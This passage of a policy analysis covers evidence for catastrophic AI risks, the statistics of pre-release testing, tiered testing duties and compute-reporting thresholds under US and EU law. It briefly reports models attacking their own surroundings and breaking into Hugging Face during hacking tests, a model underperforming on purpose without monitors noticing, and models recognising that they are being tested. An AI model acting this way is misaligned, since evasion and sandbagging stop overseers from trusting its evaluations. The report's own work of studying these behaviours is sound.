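Only one of the panel's findings comes close to testing the mechanism behind gradual disempowerment, in which people who lose their economic role also lose political influence. In an experiment, people who heard that AI replaces jobs participated less in politics. The experiment tested the effect of hearing about job losses rather than losing a job, so it supports the link only weakly.

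Other indicators measure how far AI has spread rather than the damage it does. AIAIAI.FYI reports that GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that 42% of LinkedIn posts in July 2026 were written entirely by AI, up from 30% in March. Even if the estimate is right, a dull AI-written post may do no more harm than one written by a person.

According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, the Stanford panel also concluded that AI is changing billions of lives while the public has had little say in its development. This lack of influence over AI itself does not show that people have lost influence over their governments or employers because of AI.

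Researchers have not agreed on how to measure human influence or on the level at which a decline should cause alarm. None of the studies above tracks, for example, workers' share of income or the share of government decisions that people still make. Nor has anyone observed losses of influence in work, politics and culture reinforcing one another, the step that would turn several separate problems into a catastrophe. The answer to the FAS's question about timing is discouraging, because it may take years of data to distinguish a lasting decline from a temporary one, and by then the people who have lost influence may be poorly placed to reverse it.

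### The five dangers compared

The grades in the table are rough judgements. "Strong" means that several sources provide direct measurements or documentation, "moderate" means that direct evidence exists but has serious limits, and "weak" means that the evidence is indirect or very thin.

| Danger | Ability | Use by people or models | Harm so far | Steps nobody has observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
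| Cyberattack | Strong against poorly defended networks, moderate against well-defended software | Strong: criminals and states use AI, and models have attacked without orders | Real, but no disclosed incident above $1 billion | Lasting damage to well-defended critical systems |
| Biological weapons | Strong on computer tasks, weak for novices in a laboratory | Weak: very few people are known to want an epidemic | No disclosed AI incident with widespread deaths | A novice making, growing and releasing a dangerous pathogen with a model's help |
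| Loss of control | Moderate for getting out of a test, weak for lasting independence | Moderate: the main incident took place during a hacking test | Break-ins at outside organisations | A system that supports itself and withstands determined efforts to stop it |
| Mass manipulation | Strong for a single text conversation, weak for lasting change | Moderate: documented, but not known to be widespread | Large losses from fraud; no measured effect on an election | A lasting shift in opinion across a whole country |
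| Gradual social damage | Not the main question, since ordinary abilities are enough | Strong: hundreds of millions of people use AI every week | Moderate evidence of less work for young people in some jobs; the wider effects are disputed | Losses in work, politics and culture that reinforce one another |

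## Testing before release: what it can show and what it can justify

Testing a model before release can reveal a lot about its hacking ability but almost nothing about the slow social damage it might cause, because testers can only examine what they can turn into a task. The benefits of a duty to test therefore depend on how the tests work and what their results prove.

### From a threat to a threshold

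Testers start with a threat model, an account of who would do the harm and what help they would need from AI. They choose a task that stands in for one of the steps toward that harm, run the AI model on it repeatedly and score the results. Then they compare the score with a threshold, preferably one fixed in advance, above which the developer has to add protections.

OpenAI's testing of its model Astra in August 2026 is a good example. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a "Critical" level for cyber abilities. A model reaches that level if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how testers judged whether Astra met that definition. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. But it might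 have seen the answers in its training data, so OpenAI built a new benchmark from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Finally, experts tested it on a hardened browser and operating system, and it built working attacks on both.

Each of these tasks was closer to the threat than the one before. Many tests never get that close, but developers may still draw broad conclusions from them. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) advises policymakers to ask what a developer claims, what it tested and whether the two match. A high score on GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, shows that a model can answer such questions, but not that it can reason like a scientist.

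### Ruling in and ruling out

A success shows that the model has the ability, at least under the conditions of the test. A failure is harder to interpret because the testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability, a problem known as weak elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of memory flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better workflow, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several.

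Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. For misuse, they accept that something weaker than an upper bound could be enough in principle, since testers only have to be better than attackers at drawing out what the model can do. Testers can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training, but they lose most of these if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. If the worry is a model acting on its own, beating human attackers at this gives little assurance about safety, because the model may be able to use skills that no tester found.

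A model that recognises a test may also fail it on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when testers told it to, could deliberately underperform without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra, left to itself, breaks safety rules less often than Sol. But Astra may have recognised those tests too. If a model recognises that it is being tested and adopts one way of behaving throughout, a thousand runs without a violation may provide little more evidence than one.

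### What a clean sheet proves

Suppose a model does something dangerous in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a test of n independent runs produces no dangerous run, the 95% upper bound on the true rate of dangerous runs is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were above this bound, at least 95% of such tests would have included a dangerous run. So 300 clean runs bound the rate at about 1%, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs.

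Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. AI tests are often much smaller than drug trials. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, gave models ten attempts at its simulated network attack. A model that failed all ten could still have a true success rate of up to about 26% (the 3/*n* rule slightly overestimates this limit when there are so few attempts).

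*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to eight published sets of test questions. One of them, AdvBench, has 520 prompts, so a clean result puts an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful answers. That is useful if the danger would show up in one answer in 100. If it would show up in only one in 10,000, a dangerous model would still get a clean result about 95% of the time.

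The runs also have to be independent, and they often aren't. Test writers tend to produce many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the next. If 3,000 prompts come in groups of 25, with a modest correlation within each group, they carry about as much information as 880 independent prompts by Kaur's correction, which raises the bound from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%. Testers can also repeat each prompt too few times. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that models sometimes gave unsafe answers to a prompt only after many repetitions, so testers who asked three times or fewer underestimated the failure rate.

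### From a failure rate to an improbable catastrophe

The probability of a catastrophe can be higher or lower than the failure rate per run. It can be higher because people use a model far more often than testers do, so a test with no failures can be less reassuring. For example, 300 runs without a failure can't rule out that a dangerous request succeeds 1% of the time. At that rate, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

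How fast the risk grows with repeated attempts depends on how much progress a failure erases. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a task with four stages, where a model has failed all ten test runs at each stage. By their calculation, if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, it could make at least 169 attempts in the real world before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, counting each try at a stage as one attempt. If it keeps its progress after a failure, it could make only 10. Both figures assume that the model does no better in real use than it did in the tests, which the tests can't establish.

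But a test only has to cover one step on the way to a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 1% chance in a given year that someone seriously tries to make a pathogen with a model's help, and that the attempt fails in all 300 full simulations, which puts an upper bound of 1% on its chance of success. The yearly risk is then at most about 1 in 10,000. Showing this from test runs alone would take about 30,000 runs without a success. This approach works only for a specific threat, because testers have to know the other steps and roughly how likely they are.

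Better tests also help more than bigger ones. Suppose a team of experts would draw out the dangerous ability in 90% of dangerous models and wrongly report success with 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If the team would instead report success with 85% of safe models, its failure reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5. To find out how good a team is, a developer needs a positive control, a model known to have the ability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed with them. A regulator who could ask for only one more number about a test that found no danger should probably ask for this success rate.

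### A general duty with named targets

A law can impose a general duty to test for catastrophic capabilities without listing them, but each test needs a specific target. Kaur's template for reporting a clean result starts with the name of the harm and the threat model behind the test. People who insist on named threats are therefore right that tests need them, but the law itself may not need to name them, since a legislature can leave the list to a regulator who updates it.

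Incidents can suggest new behaviors to test for. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built tests in which a model given very hard hacking tasks could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is good evidence that Astra is less likely than Sol to repeat that kind of attack, but not that it would avoid other kinds.

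Open-ended testing can partly address dangers that nobody has identified. Testers explore a model without a fixed target, or use automated monitors to check its behaviour during ordinary work. OpenAI tested Astra on simulations of more than 54,000 internal coding-agent tasks, and monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as they did for Sol. Such testing can reveal unexpected behaviour, but somebody still has to recognise it. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genomic data might detect biological threats that people would miss.

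An open-ended search that finds nothing doesn't rule out much, because the 3/*n* rule applies only to a defined event that testers can count. A law could reasonably require developers to spend a stated amount of effort on open-ended testing and report what they find, but it shouldn't treat a report of no findings as proof of safety.

### How developers have acted without proof

Three times since May 2025, leading developers have publicly adopted strong safeguards before they could show that a model was dangerous.

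The first case was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether the model had this ability. But Opus 4 did clearly better than the previous model on related tasks, and some outside testers said it behaved unlike anything they had examined. Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger protections unless the company had shown that a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate models that screen questions and answers for weapons-related content, and tightened security for the weights. It also said it might remove these protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

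That July, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, as "High" in biological and chemical capability, although according to the *ChatGPT agent system card* it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) reported that Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought releasing the model without the safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating for the same reason. The later laboratory trial of novices neither confirmed the danger nor excluded it, so nobody knows whether these precautions were necessary.

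The third case ended differently. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, after the tests on the browser and operating system, it concluded that Astra had reached that level, and on 3 September it released the model with limits on its most advanced cyber abilities. If OpenAI had waited for proof before tightening security, it would have spent most of August working on a Critical model under weaker protection.

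These cases show that large companies can act on "cannot rule out" without giving up a product, which weakens the claim that the standard is unworkable, at least where the response is to add a safeguard. But the companies chose the thresholds and judged the results themselves, and outsiders could check only some of what they said. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of OpenAI's tests, argues that if a company said it had put the required security in place, the claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

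### Who should bear the burden of proof

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, would put the whole burden of proof on developers. Its recommendations for a 2023 summit, *UK AI Safety Summit*, called for laws requiring companies to prove that their experiments are safe before they develop advanced systems. If proof means showing that the failure rate is below one in a million, a developer would need 3 million independent runs without a failure for each threat, plus some assurance that the model hadn't recognised the tests. No developer could do this for every serious threat, so the rule would in effect be a ban.

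If a model can be sold unless the government proves that it is dangerous, developers benefit from weak tests, because weak tests are less likely to find evidence of danger.

It would be better to divide the burden of proof between the developer and the government. The developer would have to show that its tests would probably have found the danger if it existed, using a positive control where there is one. The government would have to show that the danger is real before blocking a release. The developer could then meet its part without proving that the danger is absent, and it would no longer gain from testing badly.

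How strong a test record with no harm must be depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Kaur imagines a regulator who thinks releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who starts with even odds that the model is dangerous. The record must then reduce those odds a hundredfold. This takes 915 harmless runs if a dangerous model causes harm in 1% of runs and a safe one in 0.5%, and about 92,000 if the rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000.

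Some critics object to any requirements on the model itself, as opposed to its use. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that rules meant to make models safe could concentrate power dangerously and prove impossible to undo. This is a serious objection to giving officials control over releases, but a much weaker one to a duty to run tests and keep the results.

### Four grades of testing duty

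The break-even formula showed that a test needs stronger justification the more it delays a release. The table lists the kind of evidence that each of four versions of the duty needs.

| Duty | What the developer must do | Evidence needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Test and keep records | Run the tests and store the results for officials | A plausible pathway to a named harm, and a test that could detect one of its steps |
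| Test and publish | Also release the results | The same, plus reason to think outsiders can use the results and attackers would gain little |
| Test and wait | Also hold the release for a fixed period | Signs that models of this kind are near the dangerous ability, and that the extra time would help |
| Test and obtain approval | Also hold the release until an official agrees | Strong evidence of a serious danger, and of a test that distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones |

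A duty to keep records serves only to produce evidence. It fits the position in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) that policy should help to generate scientific evidence as well as draw on it.

Publication lets outsiders check a developer's claims, but some details could help attackers. Anthropic left the specifics of its threat models out of its 2025 report for this reason. A law could require developers to publish their conclusion, the number of test runs and the testers' success rate with a positive control, and to send the sensitive parts only to officials.

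The value of a waiting period depends on how quickly researchers can answer the question. OpenAI settled its doubt about Astra in 25 days, so a 30-day wait could be useful for testing cyber abilities. A 30-day wait would have been too short for the novice trial in biology, which took months, but it could still give a developer time to add safeguards.

Requiring approval before release needs the strongest evidence because the official has to interpret results that show no danger as well as results that do. If the test can't distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, the official must either approve nearly everything or refuse nearly everything. Tests for cyberattack capability come closest to meeting this standard, since testers can watch a model break into a real browser. Tests for loss of control are much further from it while models can recognise that they are being tested, and there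 are no tests for dangers nobody has identified.

### Too late, or too early

Some critics think that testing before release comes too late. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* points out that by then a dangerous model already exists inside the company, where someone could steal it or release it by accident. Changes made after testing can also make the result invalid, and researchers have removed a model's safety training for as little as $200. The attack on Hugging Face strengthens the critics' case. Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased model had a key role in the attack, and a duty to test just before release would not have covered that model.

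This is a good reason to test earlier as well. OpenAI now requires Astra and similar models to pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model respects its limits, before staff can use them internally. A law could require the same, along with further tests at set points during training. Even those tests would come too late for a model that escapes in the middle of training, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that milder versions of a dangerous ability may not appear first. Isolation and monitoring during training matter more against that danger than any test of the finished model. Release is still a sensible deadline for tests of misuse by the public, because people outside the company can't misuse a model until they have access to it. Meeting that deadline matters most when a developer plans to publish the weights, since nobody can recall them afterwards.

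Other critics think testing comes too early, because people discover a technology's real risks only by using it. Chesterman (2023) describes a dilemma that David Collingridge set out in 1980. While a technology is new, society could control it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do, and by the time the harm is clear, control has become slow and expensive. In 1906 a Royal Commission studied the dangers of the motor car in Britain and worried most about dust. Its members could not have discovered climate change by testing cars, although they could have found out whether the brakes worked.

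AI testing has similar limits. It can check for a named ability but will miss many effects that depend on how millions of people use a model. Even for named abilities, the first result may change with better tools, as the jump from 5% to 71% shows. A developer that has kept its tests and records can repeat the tests when new tools appear. If the model then crosses a threshold, the developer can restrict or withdraw it, provided it has kept control of the weights.

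## Compute reporting: a duty triggered by scale

A duty to report compute can take effect before any test, because a company must reserve machines for a large training run months in advance and so knows roughly how big the run will be.

### Counting the operations

Engineers usually estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text, often a little shorter than a word, that a model learns from. For each token, the computer uses two operations per parameter to multiply it by another number and add the result to a running total, then about four more to work out how to adjust it. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only these active parameters.

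Suppose a developer plans a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

This is just under 10^26 operations, the threshold in most American laws and bills on frontier AI. Training would take about four weeks on a cluster that can perform 10^20 operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed.

The counting rules determine whether the duty applies to a total this close to the threshold. Developers usually train a model further after the main run, for instance by rewarding it for correct solutions to problems. If this later training added 5% to the compute, the total would be about 1.01 × 10^26 and the duty would apply. A reporting rule that the US Department of Commerce proposed in the Federal Register (2024) counted later training. It also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, because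 a developer who counted the pair as one would report half the true total.

### From Executive Order 14110 to the state laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful general-purpose models. The companies had to describe their training plans, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests. The order set the threshold at 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

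The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president demand information from companies to study whether American industry can support national defence. The department therefore presented the reports largely as a survey of the defence industry, and did not have to show that any model was dangerous. It wanted to learn which dangerous capabilities companies had found in their models, and also whether the government should stimulate the development of more.

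The department sent companies a compulsory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. The rule would have required companies to email the department every quarter about any training run above 10^26 operations that they had under way or planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent questions for the company to answer within 30 days. The department planned a separate survey for the biological models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

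The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The company can then argue that the model does not pose the risks usual for its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as risky.

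US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much stricter use of the 10^26 threshold in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, their bill would require developers above the threshold to submit models to the Department of Energy for testing. A company that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The department could propose a different threshold, but Congress would have to approve the change.

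As of late 2026, Congress has not passed this bill or any other federal AI law, and the binding American thresholds are in state law. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that California, New York and Illinois have all set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. A 2026 executive order by Trump on voluntary reviews sets no numerical threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency choose the models.

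| Measure | Compute threshold | What crossing it leads to | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the Commerce rule | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Reports to the Commerce Department | Revoked; rule never final |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notification and a presumption of serious risk | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Safety duties, heavier for large companies | In force since January 2026 |
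| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Safety duties | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Safety duties, including yearly audits for large companies | Signed in July 2026; audits from 2028 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | 10^26 | Compulsory government testing before release | Not passed |

Jonathan Tam's *United States*, a summary of frontier AI rules, is the source for the New York dates and the Illinois audit dates. The state laws use compute to decide which companies must publish safety plans or report incidents. The duties that lawyers list for these laws don't include reporting training runs or clusters, so the United States seems to have compute thresholds but no compute reporting.

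### The argument from scale

The case for compute reporting has three premises:

- Dangerous capabilities appear first in the models that took the most compute to train.
- Developers know the size of a training run before anyone knows what the model can do.
- Reporting the size costs very little.

If all three are true, a government can find out early and cheaply which few projects deserve a closer look. The argument doesn't depend on a named threat, so it appeals to people who worry about diffuse dangers. The reporting duty works much like the tonnage bands in chemicals law.

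But the argument does not establish that any danger exists. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, ten of them above the threshold. Three of the 1,000 are dangerous, and two of those three are among the ten. Officials who examine the ten largest models could find two dangerous ones, while officials who examined ten at random would have only about a 3% chance of picking even one. If none of the 1,000 were dangerous, the officials would still receive the same ten reports.

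Compute therefore helps officials decide which models to examine. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, because compute is only a rough guide to a model's capabilities, and capabilities are only a rough guide to the harm it will do. The paper recommends using compute thresholds to select models for scrutiny and some precautionary measures, but not to make high-stakes decisions directly. A government that blocked a model merely because its training took 10^26 operations would be treating a reason to examine the model as evidence that it is dangerous.

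### Smaller models that beat larger ones

Computer scientist Sara Hooker challenged the premise about capabilities in a 2024 essay, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that the thresholds governments had designed would probably fail to reduce risk. For example, she noted that Falcon 180B, a 2023 model, had 180 billion parameters, but much smaller models outperformed it within about a year, including a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion.

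The small Llama had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth as much compute. Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^24 operations for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama. Hooker's example is still a good one, because a threshold set between the two would have caught the weaker model and missed the stronger one.

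In the best-known case for thresholds, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect guide to risk, but they think it is the most suitable initial filter available. It correlates with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can check it. Their claim is comparative, so a small model that beats a large one doesn't refute it unless some other measure would have done better at the same stage. Capability tests would be more informative, but officials would get the results much later. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), people often learn what a system can do only after training or even deployment.

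The argument also requires only that dangerous capabilities appear *first* in the largest models. Llama 3 overtook Falcon, but by then the most capable models were larger than either. The Chinese company DeepSeek is a harder case. Its V3 model of December 2024 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the usual American threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 with further training in step-by-step reasoning. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests, only four months after OpenAI had shown an early version of o1. The capability did appear first at a company with far more compute, but a register of the largest runs would have given officials only a few months' warning before it spread.

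Sometimes even the leading model takes less compute to train than the one it replaces. Epoch AI, which tracks industry trends, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI had found that it could gain more by training a smaller model further on reasoning. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs, so this may be a temporary exception. Still, anyone who had ranked the two models by training compute would have examined the less capable one first.

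Specialised models are another exception, as Newsom argued when he vetoed SB 1047. ESM3, a 2024 model that designs proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train, which is a hundredth of the general threshold in Biden's order but ten times its threshold for models trained on biological data. The lower threshold shows that a compute filter can target a specific threat, but setting one requires some reason to think that this kind of model could help cause the harm.

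Developers and users can also make a model more capable after training. Tom Davidson and colleagues (2023) studied techniques such as giving a model access to tools or letting it make several attempts and choose the best. Most of the techniques improved results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. A model from a 2 × 10^25 run might therefore perform some tasks as well as one from a 10^26 run. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines ways to gain capability without crossing a legal threshold, including reusing an existing model and spending more compute each time a model answers a question.

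These examples weaken the premise but don't refute it. Officials still have good reason to look at a project with a large run, though a small run is weak evidence that a project is safe.

### How quickly a threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 / 3^*t* operations after *t* years. This falls to 10^25 when 3^*t* = 10:

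*t* = ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order would have taken about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the European threshold.

The threefold rate is close to a 2024 estimate from Epoch AI, which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. Over that range, a tenfold saving takes between 1.4 and 3.9 years. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the measured gain came from innovations that save more compute in large runs than in small ones. If so, small developers have gained less than average, and a threshold becomes outdated more slowly for them.

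The largest training runs have kept growing. In early 2025, no known model had crossed 10^26 operations, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. By July 2026 a handful had, and Mondaq cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, puts the leading models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

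Because of these two trends, legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover every model with a given dangerous capability, but keep raising it to cover only the few most advanced models. Sacks wants a law that covers only the most advanced. In October 2026 he objected that Anthropic's draft bill treats models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, and said the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

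Sacks's argument is the stronger one for a reporting duty. The duty is meant to give officials early notice of new capabilities, which are most likely to come from the largest projects. By the time a capability is available for a tenth of the compute, testers have had about two years to study it in larger models. If they found it dangerous, a register of large runs would be of little help, and officials should respond directly, for example by requiring safeguards on any model with the capability. The threshold should therefore rise with the frontier, so someone must be able to change it.

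Legislators have been reluctant to delegate this power. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered. According to the California Assembly, legislators removed that provision in response to opposition and instead had the state's technology department recommend changes every year. These take effect only if the legislature enacts them. This protects companies from an official extending the law alone, but an outdated threshold can stay in force for years.

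### Whether over-inclusion costs only paperwork

Casper and colleagues argue that if a threshold catches a harmless project, the company only has to fill in some extra forms. The Commerce Department's estimate supports them. It expected its rule to affect between zero and 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total, which comes to $1 million at an assumed $200 an hour. Whether the reports are worth that cost depends largely on what officials do with them. If the reports gave officials a 1% chance of preventing a $100 billion disaster, they would be worth the cost as long as the yearly chance of such a disaster was above 1 in 1,000. If they gave officials only a 1-in-10,000 chance of preventing it, the yearly chance of disaster would have to be above 1 in 10.

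The estimate leaves out several drawbacks, including the risk of leaks. The department acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive", since it would have included each company's plans for the next six months and how it protected its weights. A single government register containing both would be an obvious target for rivals and foreign spies. The Defense Production Act keeps such information confidential unless the president finds that withholding it would harm national defence. Much of the danger comes from the detailed answers, and a report with only the size and date of a run would be far less useful to a thief.

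The duty could also grow. The proposed rule listed the topics the department would ask about but added that these "may not be limited to" the list. Casper and colleagues are right about a form with fixed contents, but the proposed rule was closer to a standing power to ask questions. Albergotti's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI compared SB 53 with the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970. That law seemed to simply require considering the environment, but it led to long court battles that held up construction. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because SB 53 does not let private parties sue over a company's failure to comply (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). A reporting law without such a right, and without any power to hold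 up a project, lacks what made the environmental law so burdensome.

Some supporters see reporting as a step towards control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes an end state in which only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky frontier systems. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, an expert panel convened by Newsom recommended in November 2026 that California make developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, and that the state be able to limit the use of AI to design AI. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, welcomes the plan because it would let the state cap the compute a company devotes to AI-run research. Disclosure would fill a gap, because this compute is not part of any single training run. But a cap restricts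 what companies may do and needs much stronger evidence, so legislators should vote on the two separately.

The worry about executive power is more serious than it was in 2024. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, suggests that a president who disliked an AI company could most easily abuse two powers in a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act: the power to write new rules and the power to order an emergency shutdown. A compute report gives a president neither. The June suspension also shows that an administration can stop a model without a compute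 register. But a register would give a hostile official advance notice of a company's plans, which is a good reason for a statute, rather than an executive order, to specify who may see the reports and for what purpose.

Over-inclusion becomes a problem when the same threshold triggers heavier duties than reporting. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the developer of a harmless model trained with just over 10^26 operations would have to submit it to government testing and hand over its weights and code on request.

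### Thresholds based on money

Legislators have also tried to identify the most important developers by their revenue or spending. SB 1047's cost threshold of $100 million, for example, would have risen with inflation every year. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers that have crossed 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Legislators added a revenue test, at first set at $100 million, to avoid overburdening small startups, according to an earlier California Assembly committee analysis. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind Anthropic's draft bill would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion. If the bill kept that test, it would largely address Sacks's worry about startups.

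A revenue threshold is practical because accountants already audit revenue, better algorithms don't make the figure obsolete, and a company above the threshold can afford to comply. But revenue measures a company's ability to bear a duty and is weak evidence of whether its models are dangerous. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the following spring without selling any product. A revenue test would have missed it, but a test of research spending would have covered it once it spent enough.

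A threshold based on the cost of a single run has the same weakness as one based on compute. DeepSeek put the computing cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. That is far below the $100 million threshold in SB 1047. Total spending on AI research is harder to shrink in this way because it includes failed experiments and later training, which a count of one run's operations leaves out.

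The expert report that Newsom commissioned after his veto recommended thresholds that also consider a model's capabilities and how many people use it, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. Those are better guides to harm, but a developer doesn't know them until it has trained or released the model, so they suit duties that begin at release, such as monitoring how people use it. Compute is still the most direct measure for requiring advance notice of a training run, and a spending test can add companies whose largest single run gives a misleading picture of their work. A revenue test is best used only to decide which companies bear the more expensive duties, because even a startup with little revenue can afford to report that it is training an unusually large model.

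## The evidence that recent laws and bills require

Thresholds of computing power and money determine which companies a law covers. Its other definitions determine which dangers those companies must look for and what an official must show before stopping a model. The laws and bills of the past two years differ on all four parts of an evidential standard: which threats they list, how likely the harm must be, what duty or power follows, and who must show what.

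All four concern the evidence that a law requires once it is in force. Legislators can pass the law on much weaker evidence. In its findings, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* claims only that "there is concern" about what carelessly developed systems could do. That is a reasonable basis for requiring companies to publish and report, which is most of what the act does, though it would be a weak reason to ban a model.

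### One definition in three states

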